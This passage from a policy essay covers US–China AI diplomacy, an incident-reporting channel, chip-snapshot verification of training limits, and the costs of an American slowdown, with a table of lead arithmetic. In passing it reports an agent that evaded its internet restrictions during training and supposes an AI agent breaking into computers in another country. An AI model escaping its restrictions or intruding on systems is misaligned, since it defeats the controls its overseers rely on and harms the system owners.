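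Other countries take no part in these talks, but China has offered them a role in a separate organization. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai, and Xi promoted it to Asian and Pacific leaders that autumn. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. Members would probably get more access to Chinese technology than influence over Chinese laboratories.

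In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that for the channel to work, each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which ones to share. An AI agent that broke into computers in the other country would be a likely case. So far, the United States has only state laws on reporting such incidents.

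A limit on training would be much harder to verify. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit describes one method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips, compare the snapshots with the developer's account of its training runs, and repeat short stretches of training to check that account. This works only for chips that the inspectors know about, so China would have to declare its smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that these made up about a third of Chinese companies' computing power at the end of 2025.

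Opponents of a deal argue that China could cheat and use the time to catch up. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the present relationship allows, because China is near enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up. Supporters reply that early steps need little trust. The Institute for Progress recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress while experts prepare ways to verify a later agreement. A government loses almost nothing by warning a rival about a runaway agent, even if the rival never does the same. Everything else depends for now only on the word of two presidents, which the next American president could ignore.

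### Slowing down

The United States could also use its lead to buy time for safety research. Amodei made the best-known case for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He asked for an extra year or two and proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, coordination among companies on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to do the same. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress.

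Developers had already made several short pauses. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes how the company halted part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run for longer, until 28 August. Anthropic reported that month that it had stopped outside hacking tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In late September OpenAI stopped most other work with its most capable models after an agent evaded its internet restrictions during training. By early December OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

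None of these pauses shows what a long national slowdown would cost. If the American lead is L months, the United States delays its progress by d months and China delays its own by e, the new lead is

L − d + e

The table starts with a lead of six months. Its last column gives the compute advantage that would create a lead as long as the delay, calculated from the compute formula with effective compute growing 15-fold a year.

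| American delay | Result if China does not slow down | Chinese delay needed for a tie | Compute advantage needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | America 5.5 months ahead | None | 1.1 to 1 |
| One year | China 6 months ahead | 6 months | 15 to 1 |
| Two years | China 18 months ahead | 18 months | 225 to 1 |

A two-week halt by every American laboratory would use up about 8 per cent of the lead, and a year-long halt would last twice as long as the lead. A halt at OpenAI alone would reduce the lead by less, because Anthropic and Google could carry on.

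Some estimates of the lead are longer. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold compute advantage is worth one to two years, which might be long enough for Amodei's shorter delay. The compute formula also gives the leading American laboratories a lead of just over a year, but copying has probably cut the real lead to about half that. If Washington stopped all the copying, America could delay for one year and finish about level with China. A two-year delay would require China's agreement, since no plausible tightening of chip controls would produce the necessary compute advantage of 225 to 1.

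AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with rules in the United States and extending them to other countries later. It argues that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from. This is a good point, but it applies mainly after China has caught up. Until then, Chinese developers can keep learning from existing American models and don't have to find the next improvement themselves.

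At present each AI company decides for itself whether to slow down, and its promises bind neither its competitors nor its next chief executive. Outside evaluators could verify that a laboratory had stopped a training run if they could see all its computers. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a guest post on Noahpinion, proposes that officials first define the level at which automated research becomes dangerous, then give companies incentives to slow down only if they cross it. This would preserve the lead until there was a reason to slow down, but officials would have to set the threshold correctly the first time. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, however, describes political institutions as very slow to act.

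Trump opposes a slowdown. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that he said in November that he would accept "reasonable" rules but not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value, and that "whoever wins SI wins". Some Democrats in Congress want to go further than Amodei. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Even if a later president agreed with her, Beijing would have to decide whether to join.
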